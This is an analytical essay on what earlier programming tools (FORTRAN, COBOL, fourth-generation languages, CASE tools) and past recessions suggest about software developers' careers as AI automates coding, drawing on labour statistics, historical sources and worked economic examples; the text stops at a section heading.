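# What earlier programming tools, the dot-com bust and the 2008 recession show about developers' careers under automation

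## What a past episode can tell us about a career

New programming tools have repeatedly automated part of software developers' work, and some developers have repeatedly lost their jobs in economic slumps. Since AI systems began to write usable code in the early 2020s, people forecasting developers' future have often looked back at those episodes. Many of them are reassured, arguing that the profession grew each of the many times experts declared programmers obsolete and so will grow again.

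Gorelik (2026), who teaches in a computer science department, writes in *Sixty-five years of "no more programmers"* that every ten or fifteen years someone announces that programmers are about to become unnecessary. Each time, according to Gorelik, the kind of programming the new tool targeted has dwindled, but more people than before have ended up writing programs. O'Reilly, in *The End of Programming as We Know It*, explains the growth by price, saying that as software became easier to create, it became cheaper, so people bought more of it. Osmani (2025), in *The Efficiency Paradox*, makes the claim about output, that people have written far more software each time it became easier to write.

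These are separate claims. More software need not mean more jobs, because each programmer may also write more. The number of people who program can rise without more people earning a living as programmers. Gorelik's widening circle includes people who would never have called themselves programmers, and an accountant who learns to write database queries widens it without adding a developer's job. Growth in the profession doesn't guarantee work for the people already in it, and a 45-year-old developer with a mortgage wants to know about their own prospects.

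### Jobs, pay, people and work

If the profession grew during a past episode, it had more jobs at the end than at the start. A developer's career also depends on what those jobs pay, who holds them, and what the work involves. These can change independently, sometimes in opposite directions.

*Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) explains how pay and employment in an occupation can move in opposite directions. In a job that combines building data-entry forms, which a novice can learn in a month, with working out tax rules, which takes years to learn, the effect depends on which task is automated. If a tool automates the forms, the remaining work is harder on average, so fewer people qualify for it and those who do can charge more. If it automates the tax rules instead, many more people can do the job, and their arrival tends to pull wages down even though the tool has made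 everyone more productive. The occupation may well grow in this second case, so a forecast based only on headcount would miss the tax specialists' loss.

US statistics separate the "computer programmer", who writes code to somebody else's design, from the "software developer", who also works out what to build. Gorelik argues that automation keeps hitting the narrower role and missing the broader one, so the work has moved to a higher level. That may be right, but job counts can't show whether the people in the narrower role moved into the broader one.

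An occupation can grow and its average pay can rise even as its original members come to earn less on average. In an invented example, an occupation has 1,000 members, each earning $100,000. Over ten years, 500 of them leave for other work that pays $70,000, and 700 newcomers join at $110,000. The occupation now has 1,200 members, a rise of 20 per cent, and their average pay is about $105,800. But the 500 original members who stayed still earn $100,000, the 500 who left have taken a 30 per cent cut, and the average for the original group has fallen to $85,000. The headcount would also have been 1,200 if only 50 people had left and 250 had joined.

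Leaving is not always a loss. Some of the 500 might have retired, become managers or sold a company. To find out, a researcher needs records that follow the same people from year to year, but the usual occupational statistics cover only the people who hold the job at the time.

### Displaced workers and obsolete skills

Some official figures are based on people who lost their jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026) defines a displaced worker as someone aged 20 or over who lost or left a job because the employer closed down or moved, there was not enough work, or the employer abolished the position or shift. None of these reasons relates to the worker's conduct. The Bureau surveys households every two years about job losses in the previous three calendar years, and it focuses on "long-tenured" workers, who had been with the employer for at least three years.

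The definition suits a factory closure better than a software career. The Bureau leaves out all self-employed people, so it doesn't count a freelance developer who loses all her clients. The long-tenured figures also leave out a programmer laid off after two years at a start-up, one who resigns because she sees demand for her specialism disappearing, and a graduate who never gets hired. The Bureau counts displaced people as re-employed whatever their new job is, so a former developer who now stacks shelves counts as re-employed.

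Skill obsolescence is a separate problem. *The economics of skills obsolescence* (De Grip and Van Loo, 2002) reviews the causes that economists have proposed: skills wear out or waste away through disuse, workers lose them along with their jobs, technology and organisations change, and employment shifts from one part of the economy to another. For research on new programming tools, the relevant sense is the narrow one of a skill losing market value because technology has changed, even if the developer is as good at it as ever.

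Such a loss is rarely total. O'Reilly prefers the word "obsolescent", meaning "still useful but no longer essential". An obsolescent skill may still be in demand, and may even pay well for a while. Horton and Tambe (2025), in *The death of a technical skill*, write of "declining future skill value". Because the decline is in future value, a skill can earn a good wage this year and still be a poor choice to practise for the next five.

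A developer can lose a job without having obsolete skills, or have a skill become obsolete without losing a job. A developer whose employer pays for retraining may see a skill become worthless without losing any pay, and one with up-to-date skills can lose a job because a bank withdrew the employer's loan. Each problem can also lead to the other. During a year out of work, a developer's skills weaken while employers move on to newer tools, so a job loss that had nothing to do with technology can still leave those skills obsolete.

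### Tool changes and downturns

The bad periods that programmers have survived involve two kinds of event, which people who argue from precedent tend to group together. A tool change is a new language, platform or program that alters how much human work a piece of software takes, or which skills it takes. A downturn is a period in which employers want less labour because funding or demand has fallen, whatever tools are in use.

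Suppose a region's employers commission 100 programs a year and each takes 1,000 hours, so they pay for 100,000 hours of developers' time. In a downturn they commission only 60 programs and pay for 60,000 hours. When spending recovers, they commission 100 programs again, each still takes 1,000 hours, and all the work returns. Suppose instead that a tool cuts the time per program to 500 hours. Employers who still want 100 programs now need only 50,000 hours, and an economic recovery won't restore the rest, because demand for programs never fell. The lost hours return only if the lower price leads employers to commission 200 programs.

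Whether cheaper programming leads to more or fewer jobs for programmers depends on the elasticity of demand, meaning how strongly the quantity that people buy responds when the price falls. In *Programming Deflation*, the programmer Kent Beck writes that economics gives "two contradictory answers simultaneously": fewer programmers, because machines replace their labour, and more, because cheap programs are worth writing for more purposes. A recovery from a downturn bears on neither answer. It shows that employers who stopped paying for software development for lack of money started again when they had some. The labour cost of that development had changed little, so their behaviour is weak evidence about what they will do when it has halved.

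We can still learn something about careers from a downturn. Many developers lose their jobs, and what they do next (whom they ask for help, which other trades hire them, how much pay they give up) may well resemble what people do after losing work to a tool. A developer with savings can reasonably wait out a downturn until the old kind of job returns, but that advice does not carry over to a tool change, after which the job may never return.

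Earlier tool changes are the closer precedent for AI, but only to the extent that AI resembles the earlier tools in the ways that matter. Gorelik thinks it does, because each wave automated a "chore", such as writing out syntax, and left people with the "mission" of deciding exactly what a program should do and answering for the decision. Gorelik also grants that AI now writes code in a way no earlier tool could. The record of earlier tools is therefore a fair guide if people keep making those decisions, but it is of little use if AI systems take over a good part of them, because no tool in Gorelik's cases did that.

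### When both arrive together

A new tool and a downturn can arrive within the same few years and hurt the same developer's career. Suppose a company short of money lays off a third of its programmers. Two years later it has money again, but it hires nobody because a new tool lets the remaining staff handle the work. The programmers lost their jobs because of the downturn and weren't rehired because of the tool, but in the employment figures this looks like one long decline.

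*AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026), a paper by two economists at the Federal Reserve Board, offers a way to separate two causes of such a fall, industry shocks and occupation shocks. An industry shock, such as a change in demand for what the industry sells, its access to finance or its taxes, makes the industry's whole workforce larger or smaller without changing the mix of occupations. An occupation shock changes that mix, as when a new technology, or perhaps a regulation, leads employers to want fewer developers for every hundred staff.

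To see how the separation works, suppose that 60 per cent of developers work in software firms and 40 per cent in banks. In one year the software firms shrink their total staff by 10 per cent and the banks expand theirs by 5 per cent. If developers had kept a constant share of the staff in both places, their number would have changed by 0.6 × (−10) + 0.4 × 5 = −4 per cent. In fact it fell by 9 per cent. Four points of the fall then go down to the industries, and the other five to something particular to developers. In general form:

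growth of the occupation = Σ *sᵢgᵢ* + Σ *sᵢ*(*gᵢₒ* − *gᵢ*)

Here *sᵢ* is the share of the occupation's jobs in industry *i* at the start, *gᵢ* is the growth of that industry's whole workforce, and *gᵢₒ* is the growth of the occupation within that industry. The first sum is the industry part, and the second is the occupation part.

The equation holds by construction, but its interpretation assumes that a pure industry shock would leave the mix of jobs unchanged. Crane and Soto consider this a reasonable approximation and do not test it formally. But a software firm that runs short of cash may cancel its new products and keep its sales force, in which case a shortage of money would show up as an occupation shock. Conversely, if a software firm's customers start writing their own programs with a new tool, the firm may cut jobs of every kind, and the tool's effect would look like an industry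 shock. Crane and Soto guard against one related problem by leaving out the occupation's own jobs when they measure each industry's growth. Otherwise, where developers make up much of the staff, a cut in developers would register as a decline of the industry.

### Difference-in-differences

Even after a clean tool change, a profession that grew might have grown just as much, or more, without the new tool. To measure the tool's effect, a researcher has to estimate what would have happened without it. The standard technique is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group over the same period. *Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, 2026) calls it "arguably the most popular quasi-experimental research design", where "quasi-experimental" means looking for cause and effect when nobody has assigned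 people to groups at random.

Suppose a vendor withdraws its support for programming language A, while language B carries on as before. Developers' average pay in the two languages moves as follows (the figures are invented):

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language A | $80,000 | $78,000 | −$2,000 |
| Language B | $90,000 | $99,000 | +$9,000 |

Someone who looked only at language A would conclude that the vendor had cost its developers only $2,000. Someone who compared the two groups only at the end would blame the vendor for the whole $21,000 gap, although $10,000 of it was there from the start. The World Bank's *Impact Evaluation in Practice*, a handbook for people who assess public programmes, treats both comparisons as counterfeits and combines them. The estimate is −$2,000 − $9,000 = −$11,000. If the vendor had done nothing, language A's developers would presumably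 have gained $9,000 like everybody else and would now earn $89,000 instead of $78,000.

The comparison assumes that, without the event, the two groups' average pay would have changed by the same amount. Economists call this assumption parallel trends. Researchers usually check whether the groups' pay moved together in earlier years, but Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022) warn in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* that such checks often lack the statistical power to detect a real divergence. Finding no divergence is therefore weaker evidence for parallel trends than it seems.

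The event must also have had no effect before it happened. If rumours had already lowered language A's pay from $84,000 to $80,000 before the first measurement, the true loss is $15,000. The event must not have affected the comparison group either. Suppose language A's developers retrained in B and competed for jobs there, which held B's pay at $99,000 when it would otherwise have reached $102,000. The true loss is then $14,000, and the estimate is too small because the displaced developers adapted by moving to B.

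The $11,000 is also an average that depends on which developers the table includes. If the "after" row for language A covers only those who still work in it, it leaves out the developers who gave up and left, as did the headcount of the growing occupation. A tool that spreads to nearly every developer adds another problem, because hardly any unaffected developers remain for comparison. Researchers can then compare workers whose jobs overlap heavily with what the tool does with workers whose jobs overlap less. They can learn from this whether a gap has opened between the two groups, but not whether either group gained or lost ground overall.

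## Compilers and the first predictions that programmers would not be needed, 1950s to 1970s

In the early 1950s programmers spent much of their time fitting calculations to awkward machines. John Backus, who ran the IBM project that produced the FORTRAN language, calls the work "a black art" in *Programming in America in the 1950s* (Backus, 1976). He remembered having little more to go on than the problem and the machine's manual. Nobody could read anyone else's programs, so each job started from nothing. One IBM machine of the period had a memory of 150 words and read its data from loops of punched paper tape. A long calculation on it went wrong on every second pass until someone found that the ends of the tape had been glued together with a half twist, which made the machine read every number backwards on those passes.

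Programmers at first wrote instructions as numbers in base eight. Later, according to BCS, the British professional body for computing, they could write short letter codes, which a program called an assembler turned into the numbers. The assembler reduced how much they had to look up, but they still had to spell out every step.

A high-level language removes most of those steps from the programmer's page. The programmer writes something close to ordinary mathematics or English, and a program called a compiler translates it into machine instructions. Backus, Beeber and colleagues (1957), in *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System*, give the example of one root of a quadratic equation, which takes a single line of FORTRAN:

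`ROOT = (-(B/2.0) + SQRTF((B/2.0)**2 - A*C))/A`

Two asterisks mean "to the power of", and SQRTF takes a square root. The table shows the same calculation, with A = 1, B = −6 and C = 8, for a simplified machine that can work on only one number at a time.

| Machine step | Number in the machine's working register |
|---|---|
| Load A | 1 |
| Multiply by C | 8 |
| Store the result in P | 8 |
| Load B | −6 |
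| Divide by 2 | −3 |
| Store the result in Q | −3 |
| Multiply by Q | 9 |
| Subtract P | 1 |
| Run the square-root routine | 1 |
| Subtract Q | 4 |
| Divide by A | 4 |
| Store the result in ROOT | 4 |

A, P, Q and the other variables in the formula stand for numbered places in memory. Someone coding by hand had to keep track of these places and notice that B/2 appears twice and needs to be calculated only once. The FORTRAN compiler did both jobs. It also handled loops, where a program runs through a long list of numbers and has to change the memory address on each pass. In *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III*, Backus (1981) recalls that the compiler rearranged calculations in ways that often astonished its builders.

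The compiler did not choose the formula or judge whether the answer made sense. Those decisions stayed with the programmer.

### How much labour FORTRAN saved

IBM had a commercial reason to pay for the project. Backus reckoned that in 1954 the programmers at a computer centre cost at least as much as the computer, and that between a quarter and a half of the computer's time went on finding errors. If the staff and the machine each cost $100 and half the machine's time goes on errors, programming and debugging take $150 of every $200, which is the source of his often-repeated figure of three-quarters. That share would rise as computers became cheaper.

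The FORTRAN team aimed to cut coding and debugging to less than a fifth. As evidence, Backus and colleagues described a programmer who took a one-day course and then wrote a program of 47 FORTRAN statements in four hours. The compiler turned it into about 1,000 machine instructions in six minutes. The first run gave a wrong answer, and he traced the mistake to one of his own statements and corrected it. He estimated that coding the job by hand might have taken three days. Across the early programs, FORTRAN cut coding time by a factor of about 4 to about 20.

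These figures came from FORTRAN's makers, who admitted that a single job of their own choosing was seldom a good measure. The hand-coding time was an estimate, since nobody coded the job twice. Faster coding also shortens a whole project by a smaller proportion. If coding and debugging take half of a project's time and are cut to a fifth of their former length, the project still takes 60 per cent as long as before.

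IBM sent the FORTRAN compiler to customers in April 1957, more than two years after Backus's team had begun telling them it was about six months away. In a survey a year later of 26 sites with the IBM 704, the computer FORTRAN was written for, more than half used FORTRAN for most of their problems. By the autumn of 1958, Backus reports, it was producing more than half of the machine instructions for the 66 or so 704s in use. The share of instructions overstates how much changed for programmers. If they produce instructions ten times as fast with FORTRAN as by hand, half of all instructions can come from FORTRAN while it takes up only an eleventh of their hours. The survey is better evidence that programmers' work had changed within about a year.

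### What the promoters promised and who resisted

In 1954 the FORTRAN team wrote that the system "should virtually eliminate coding and debugging". Backus later called this "hopelessly optimistic", and because of that optimism the first version did little to help people find their errors. The team also hoped that engineers and scientists would write their own programs, and it was more successful in this. By 1957 people with no programming experience had completed courses of one to three days.

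According to Gorelik, the committee that designed the business language COBOL in 1959 and 1960 agreed unanimously "that more people should be able to program". Its members wanted the language to use as much English as possible and to suit beginners, even if that made it less powerful. A line of COBOL might read MOVE amount TO total, and some people hoped that managers would be able to read such code and perhaps write it. General Electric said its G-WIZ compiler would do away with programmers by letting managers program for themselves. IBM's advertising for its PL/I language featured a miniskirted "Susie Meyers", who had no programming experience but could supposedly handle both business and scientific work.

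Managers did not start writing their own programs in COBOL. Its English wording made a statement like MOVE amount TO total easy to read, but whoever wrote the program still had to make just as many decisions, such as what should happen when the amount was missing, negative or in last year's currency.

Many programmers were hostile to the idea, then called "automatic programming". Backus compares them to a priesthood. He writes that they welcomed simple aids for clerical drudgery but met plans to open programming to everybody with "hostility and derision", which he attributes to pride in a difficult craft. He was hardly a neutral witness, since they had ignored or scorned his own project, and elsewhere he gives better reasons for their resistance. Earlier automatic systems made computers run five or ten times slower, when computer time was very expensive. Publicists had also claimed that these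 systems had an almost human understanding of what users wanted, and customers had then found them clumsy. The customers who doubted Backus's team in 1954 and 1955 were judging by that experience. Interest grew once the compiler began to produce programs that ran about as fast as hand-coded ones.

### How many programmers there were

The number of programmers grew many times over, though nobody kept a consistent count. Speakers at a 1954 training conference put the number of jobs in computing at 2,000 to 4,000. Ensmenger and Aspray's *Software as Labor Process* cites a widely quoted 1967 industry study, which estimated that there were 100,000 programmers and that employers needed at least 50,000 more. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer Manpower Outlook* (1974) gives 176,000 programmers for 1970. *Enumerating full-time programmers* uses census data and wage surveys to estimate that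 180,000 worked full time in 1973, well below what earlier reports had suggested.

These sources used different definitions and methods, so a growth rate calculated from them would mean little, but employment clearly grew. Employment in computer occupations as a whole more than quadrupled during the 1960s, to 765,000. However, 300,000 of those people were keypunch operators, who typed data onto cards, so the number of programmers may not have grown as fast.

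Pay rose as well. *Fortune* magazine reported in 1967 that competition for programmers had made programming "probably the country's highest paid technological occupation". Some New York firms were so short of staff that they sent programming work to inmates of Sing Sing prison, with the promise of a permanent job on release.

Compilers may have increased demand for programs by making them cheaper, but computers were getting cheaper in the same years, and by the early 1970s more than 100,000 of them were in use. A firm that acquires its first computer needs someone to program it, whatever the language. Ensmenger and Aspray attribute the larger and more complicated software of the mid-1960s to falling hardware prices. In *Complexity & Verification*, a history of programming methods, Zepcevski (2012) gives the new languages some of the credit, because they let more people program and made more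 elaborate systems possible. Both explanations are plausible, and they may depend on each other, since cheap computers are of little use if programming them is too expensive. Without a comparable group of computer users who had no compilers, nobody can say how much of the growth compilers caused. The 1960s are therefore poor evidence of how much demand for programming grows when only programming gets cheaper.

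The growth was also interrupted. *Employment of trained computer personnel* (1972) reports some unemployment in the field after two years of recession, following a long period of chronic shortage. The timing suggests that the cause was the recession rather than compilers, which had been in wide use for a decade.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics expected the growth to resume at a slower pace, with 250,000 programmers by 1980. Its forecasters thought easier languages and ready-made programs would "moderate" demand without reversing its growth. They did expect keypunching to shrink, from 300,000 people to 235,000, as more offices entered data directly at terminals.

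### Were "coders" automated away?

In a popular version of this history, programmers planned the calculation, low-ranking coders translated the plan into machine instructions, and the compiler then made the coders redundant. If that were true, it would be a close precedent for a forecast that AI will eliminate the jobs of people who write code but not of those who design systems.

The division does appear in the early textbooks. In reports written between 1947 and 1949, Herman Goldstine and John von Neumann divided the preparation of a problem into six steps. A scientist, usually a man, would do the first five, from the mathematics to the flow of the program, and a coder would do the last. On the ENIAC, the wartime American computer whose practice the reports drew on, the coders were almost all women. Even there, Ensmenger and Aspray write, coders often had to go back over the analysis to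 finish their own part, and some scientists ended up leaving all six steps to the coders.

Employers in the 1950s mostly did not separate coders from programmers. The company that built the UNIVAC, one of the first commercial computers, planned in 1949 to have separate coders but had dropped the idea by the time its first machine was ready in 1951. One of its managers told a customer that it employed operators and programmers and made no distinction between programmers and coders. At a 1954 conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, only eight of more than fifty participants said their groups separated the two. The US Department of Labor's 1959 list of thirteen occupations in electronic data processing did not include coders in this sense. The "coding clerk" on the list prepared data, not programs.

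Grace Hopper, who ran UNIVAC's automatic programming department, did much to spread the idea of the coder. In 1954 she described coding as the first human job that the computer would take over, but conceded that nobody had ever drawn a clear line between coders and programmers. The trade magazines of the decade rarely mentioned human coders, and about 60 per cent of the mentions between 1954 and 1960 come from three 1955 articles by Hopper and her team. She was promoting compilers to sceptical customers, and a compiler was probably easier to sell as a replacement for a lowly assistant than as a machine that did part of the customer's own work.

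The compiler seems to have removed a hard task from programmers' work, but there is little sign that it eliminated a separate class of workers. By Autor and Thompson's reasoning, automating the difficult part of a job should let many more people into it and tend to hold pay down. Newcomers did arrive in large numbers after FORTRAN and COBOL, yet pay rose, presumably because demand grew even faster than the supply of programmers. For AI to have the same outcome, demand would have to outpace supply again.

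### The deskilling argument

In the late 1970s, two critics accepted that programmers still had jobs but argued that managers were deliberately deskilling the work, breaking it into simpler pieces so that lower-paid people could do it under closer control. The sociologist Philip Kraft made this argument in *Programmers and Managers* (1977), and Joan Greenbaum, a former programmer, made it in *In the Name of Efficiency* (1979). Kraft took the idea from Harry Braverman, who had made the same case about twentieth-century work in general.

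Kraft's main example was structured programming, in which programmers build everything from a few standard patterns, such as "do this, then that" and "repeat until done", instead of letting a program jump about freely. He saw the same purpose in ready-made program parts, in teams arranged under a single chief programmer, and even in the locked computer room, where operators ran the machine and programmers could not touch it.

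Kraft and Greenbaum had both interviewed programmers and their managers. Robert Glass, a software engineer who reviews the argument in *The Plot to Deskill Software Engineering*, says the interviews suggested to both that the work had become less fun and more tightly managed. Greenbaum contrasted the bright rebels of the 1960s with a "more plodding" new breed. Kraft was astounded to find that programmers grumbled but largely accepted their managers' point of view. The interviews are reasonable evidence of how the job felt to the people interviewed. They can't show that the average programmer needed less skill or earned less than before, because that would require measuring skill or pay at two dates.

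Dijkstra (1978), in *A book review*, attacked Kraft on this ground. Edsger Dijkstra, the Dutch computer scientist most closely associated with structured programming, was defending his own work. He complained that Kraft offered almost no evidence, in particular for the charge that managers routinely replaced experienced programmers with younger, cheaper ones. Dijkstra thought competent people were so scarce that only a foolish manager would do this. In his account, machines had taken over the tedious clerical work and left the parts that needed thought. Society had also started asking for more ambitious programs, so the profession needed more intellectual sophistication than before.

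That may be right, but Dijkstra's evidence was no better than Kraft's, since he relied on the managers he had met. In the part of the review that matters most for careers, he conceded that older programmers who had entered the trade without much formal training might have trouble finding work because the job had become too demanding for them. Kraft feared instead that skilled people would be stuck in simple work, but older programmers may lose out in both accounts.

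Writing about three decades later, Glass checks some of the forecasts. Kraft, Greenbaum and like-minded critics had expected programming work to be divided further, but Glass cites the growing complexity of software as proof that it was not. They had also expected managers to bring maintenance, the upkeep of old programs, under bureaucratic control, and he says this had still not happened. Computers had spread from locked rooms to almost everywhere. He also notes that people had largely stopped discussing structured programming, but this is weaker evidence because programmers had adopted many of its habits. Glass agrees with the critics that managers backed prescribed methods mainly to gain control over the work, and he thinks such methods had little to do with creativity.

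Ensmenger and Aspray's assessment of Kraft seems the fairest. They argue that he accurately described what many managers wanted but mistook their ambitions for results.

### The software crisis as a labour crisis

From the 1960s onwards, people in the industry complained of a "software crisis", in which projects ran late, went over budget and produced unreliable programs. Ensmenger and Aspray argue that this was largely a labour crisis, and that employers adopted new languages and methods because they could not find, train or manage enough programmers. The System Development Corporation, which wrote the software for an American air-defence system, trained 7,000 programmers and analysts between 1956 and 1961 and then struggled to keep them. Staff turnover across the industry approached 25 per cent a year.

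More recruits did not solve the problem, because employers could not tell which of them would be good programmers. An early study at IBM suggested that exceptional programmers were ten times as efficient as average ones. IBM's aptitude test became a standard filter, but research on such tests was inconclusive, and a degree in mathematics predicted very little. A language that let an ordinary recruit do the work of an expert therefore appealed to employers. When the crisis continued anyway, attention moved to how the work was organised. Speakers at a NATO conference in 1968 called for software to adopt the mass-production techniques of industry.

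Willis Ware, a computer scientist, wrote in 1965 that no improvement in languages would shorten "the thinking, the analysis, that is inherent in the programming process". The fourth-generation languages and CASE tools of the 1980s had the same limitation.

The shortage made it easy for programmers to change employers, but they seldom rose into management and still worried about their futures. A research group on computer personnel warned in the early 1960s that programming tended to be a "dead-end" profession for many people, however good they were at it. Some programmers also feared burning out by forty. Employers used these fears in recruitment. In a 1966 advertisement, one employer asked programmers whether they were working their way towards obsolescence.

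The fear was justified for one skill, coding by hand in machine instructions. This had been most of the job in 1954, but within a few years a scientist with a day's training could get much of the same result. The skill did not become worthless immediately. IBM still promised in its PL/I advertisements to free customers from assembler, which suggests that many were using it. The skill was obsolescent in O'Reilly's sense, while the market for people who could program in some language kept expanding.

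It is much harder to establish whether the same people moved from one to the other. Ensmenger and Aspray, whose account covers only the United States, say that historians know very little about the typical software developer's experience because most surviving sources give the employer's side. Kraft believed that managers pushed out older programmers to save money, while Dijkstra believed that the work had become too demanding for some of them. Both beliefs could be tested with records that followed the same few hundred programmers from 1955 to 1970, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics noted in 1974 that the major surveys had only recently begun to include computer occupations.

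## Fourth-generation languages and CASE tools in the 1980s

By the early 1980s, businesses that ran on COBOL programs had begun to complain about how long they waited for new ones. *CASE Technology as a Mediating Factor in Analyst and Programmer Job Outcomes* (Truman, 1992) collects surveys from the period. Managers of computing departments reported average backlogs of 18 to 36 months. One paperboard manufacturer took three years to deliver a large system, and the request sat in a queue for two of those years. Meanwhile, programmers and analysts spent about half their time maintaining old programs.

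Software vendors offered two remedies, fourth-generation languages (4GLs) and computer-aided software engineering (CASE) tools. With a 4GL, users describe the report or form they want and the system produces the program. A CASE tool turns design diagrams into documents and code.

### What a 4GL did

Suppose a sales manager wants the 1985 sales total for each region, from a file that holds one record per sale, sorted by region. A COBOL programmer has to describe the file and the printed page field by field, and then spell out a procedure like this:

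1. Open the file and print the headings.
2. Read the next record. If there are no more, go to step 6.
3. If the sale is not from 1985, go back to step 2.
4. If the region has changed since the last sale counted, print the old region's total and reset the total to zero.
5. Add the amount to the total and go back to step 2.
6. Print the final total and close the file.

Even this short procedure has traps. At the first sale there is no old region, so step 4 needs an exception, and a programmer who forgets to print a total in step 6 leaves the last region out of the report. The full program takes a page or more. In the style of FOCUS, a 4GL of the time, the same request takes five short lines:

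```
TABLE FILE SALES
SUM AMOUNT
BY REGION
IF YEAR EQ 1985
END
```

The system works out the steps and lays out the page. EDP Analyzer (1975), a newsletter for computing managers, had described this goal ten years earlier. It predicted that such languages would take over housekeeping tasks like opening and closing files, and would eventually let users say what they wanted done instead of how to do it.

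James Martin, a consultant and the best-known promoter of 4GLs, had a standard test problem: give a 6 per cent raise to every engineer whose job ratings averaged 7 or better. He had a COBOL solution of a dozen pages and one of a page or two in Mark IV, an early 4GL. Nicholas Rawlings solved it for him with a single statement in Nomad, a later product. The problem suited these languages very well because it applied one rule to every record in a file. A payroll system with forty exceptions to the rule would have shrunk much less, because somebody would still have had to state each exception.

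Harel and McLean (1985), in *The Effects of Using a Nonprocedural Computer Language on Programmer Productivity*, compared nonprocedural languages, in which the user states the result, with procedural languages, in which the programmer writes out the steps. Truman reports that individual programmers produced more with nonprocedural languages, but that procedural languages used the machine more efficiently. FORTRAN's first customers had faced the same trade-off. In an invented example, a report costs $4,000 to write in COBOL and $10 a night to run, while in a 4GL it costs $1,000 to write and $20 a night to run. The 4GL version is cheaper until the 300th night, or until the 600th if computing costs half as much. So 4GLs suited occasional reports better than a bank's heavy nightly processing, though falling hardware prices made them economical for more kinds of work.

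### What the forecasters said

Martin made his forecast the title of his 1982 book, *Application Development Without Programmers*, which also brought the term "fourth-generation language" (4GL) into formal use. The Santa Fe railroad gave the idea some practical support when it built a system with a 4GL called MAPPER, reasoning that it was easier to teach railway staff MAPPER than to teach programmers how a railway works.

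In 1981 a small British company went further with a program generator called The Last One. Users picked options from menus, and it wrote the program in BASIC, a simple language common on small computers. According to Gorelik, its creator explained the name by calling it "the last human-produced program that needs to be written".

On 4 September 1987 the Israeli newspaper *Maariv* ran the headline "programming, a profession with no future". Ezra Ben-Kochav, the specialist it quoted, argued that programming was a shrinking part of each system because 4GLs, "artificial-intelligence languages" and application generators required much less professional knowledge and cut development time in half. He also cited American studies in which fewer students were choosing computer science, which he attributed to falling demand for graduates.

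Even then, not everyone in the industry believed such claims. INPUT's *Fourth Generation Languages Update* (1985), a market research report subtitled "Potential Unrealized", called them "all too familiar" to anyone who knew the history of programming languages.

Ben-Kochav may well have been right that the new tools halved development time, but the conclusion about jobs doesn't follow, in large part because of the backlog. A department that completes requests as fast as they arrive, and has 24 months of work waiting, would need another 24 months to clear the queue if a tool doubled its output, since half of that output would go to new requests. Its manager would have no reason to dismiss anyone until then. The visible queue also understated what users wanted. One survey cited by Truman put demand for four classes of system at 100 to 500 per cent above supply. At the bottom of that range,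 a tool that doubled output would only just have met existing demand. These figures probably exaggerate, because users tend to ask for more than they would pay for. Still, employers clearly had uses for more software, and demand for programmers kept climbing through the decade. Computers were also getting cheaper, as they had in the 1960s, so it is again impossible to say how much of the growth the tools caused.

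Wasserman and Gutz made the most careful and mildest forecast of the period in *The Future of Programming* (1982), an article in the professional magazine *Communications of the ACM*. They divided their predictions into those for the next five years, the rest of the century and the early twenty-first century, and admitted that the last group was highly speculative.

| Forecast in 1982 | What happened |
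|---|---|
| By 1987, debugging tools that work on the code the programmer wrote, not on the machine's version of it | These became ordinary equipment |
| By 2000, cheap ready-made software for personal computers in place of much custom work | This happened |
| By 2000, systems that programmers assemble from well-documented components | This largely happened, through shared libraries of code |
| By 2000, database queries in something close to natural language | SQL came part of the way |
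| After 2000, users who carry out common programming tasks themselves | Spreadsheets made this normal well before 2000 |
| After 2000, programmers who write formal specifications or rules from which the machine makes the program | This stayed a specialist practice, and the AI systems of the 2020s work from ordinary prose |

*The future of programming* predicted that, as these changes arrived, the application programmer's job would become "increasingly analysis-oriented", with less time spent writing code and more spent working out what users needed. That would have been hard on people who wrote excellent COBOL but disliked interviewing users. Employers were already moving in this direction. By 1985, advisers to computing departments were recommending that firms that adopted the new tools abolish or reduce the division between programmers and analysts. The later growth of the "software developer"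 category in American statistics also fits the prediction, though job counts don't show who moved into those jobs.

### What a CASE tool did

A 4GL replaced code with a short description. CASE tools supported an earlier stage of a project, when analysts drew diagrams of the system before anyone wrote code. A data flow diagram might show an order arriving from a customer, a process that checks it against a file of credit limits, and an approved order going to the warehouse. A CASE tool stored the diagram on a computer, along with a dictionary of every item in it. If the analyst drew a process that needed a credit limit and no file contained one, a tool with consistency checks could flag the missing data. The tool could also use the dictionary to produce documents, screen layouts and some of the code.

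The amount of code a CASE tool could generate depended on the product. A COBOL program has a Data Division, which describes the records, and a Procedure Division, which contains the instructions. Truman examined a 1988 inventory of 25 CASE tools and found that 17 could generate the Data Division or its equivalent in another language, but only 8 could generate anything like the Procedure Division. Excelerator, the market leader with 28.9 per cent of sales, needed add-ons to produce even rudimentary instructions. A few products could do more, and those that automated Martin's own design method could generate hundreds of thousands of lines of COBOL overnight.

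### Why firms bought CASE tools and then stopped using them

Vendors promoted the tools as much for reducing maintenance as for speeding up development. They argued that better analysis would catch misunderstandings before coding began, so programmers would have fewer changes to make after delivery. This appealed to managers whose staff spent half their time on old programs, but buyers would have to wait years to find out whether it was true.

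Fewer than one in ten analysts and programmers had used a CASE tool by 1988, and many firms that bought one later stopped using it. *Some implications for CASE*, a 2004 conference paper, attributes the uneven results to a mismatch between the method built into the tool and the one the firm's developers followed in practice.

Truman's inventory shows how easily that could happen. Analysts drew data flow diagrams in either of two sets of symbols, and four of the 25 tools supported only one set, so a team trained in the other had to learn new symbols to use them. The problem was worse for program logic, the rules for what a program does in each case. Truman cites an experiment in which programmers sorting out conditions did best with decision trees, which are branching diagrams with one question at each fork, and next best with structured English, a restricted form of ordinary prose. None of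 the 25 tools offered either, so a programmer could be better off working by hand.

Another weakness was that most tools helped with only the early stages of development or only the code. If a tool drew the design but people wrote the program by hand, a programmer fixing an urgent fault would change the program but not the diagram. After a few dozen such fixes, the diagram would no longer match the program, and people would have little reason to open the tool.

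Attempts to measure the effect on performance produced mixed results, which depended heavily on training, the size of the project and whether the staff already followed a structured method. Research that Truman cites suggests the gains were modest because people's behaviour had a large influence on productivity and quality, while methods and tools had only a small to moderate one. When researchers asked programmers which of 20 tools had helped their productivity most, they named interactive debuggers and screen editors.

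### Tool builders and tool users at a consulting firm

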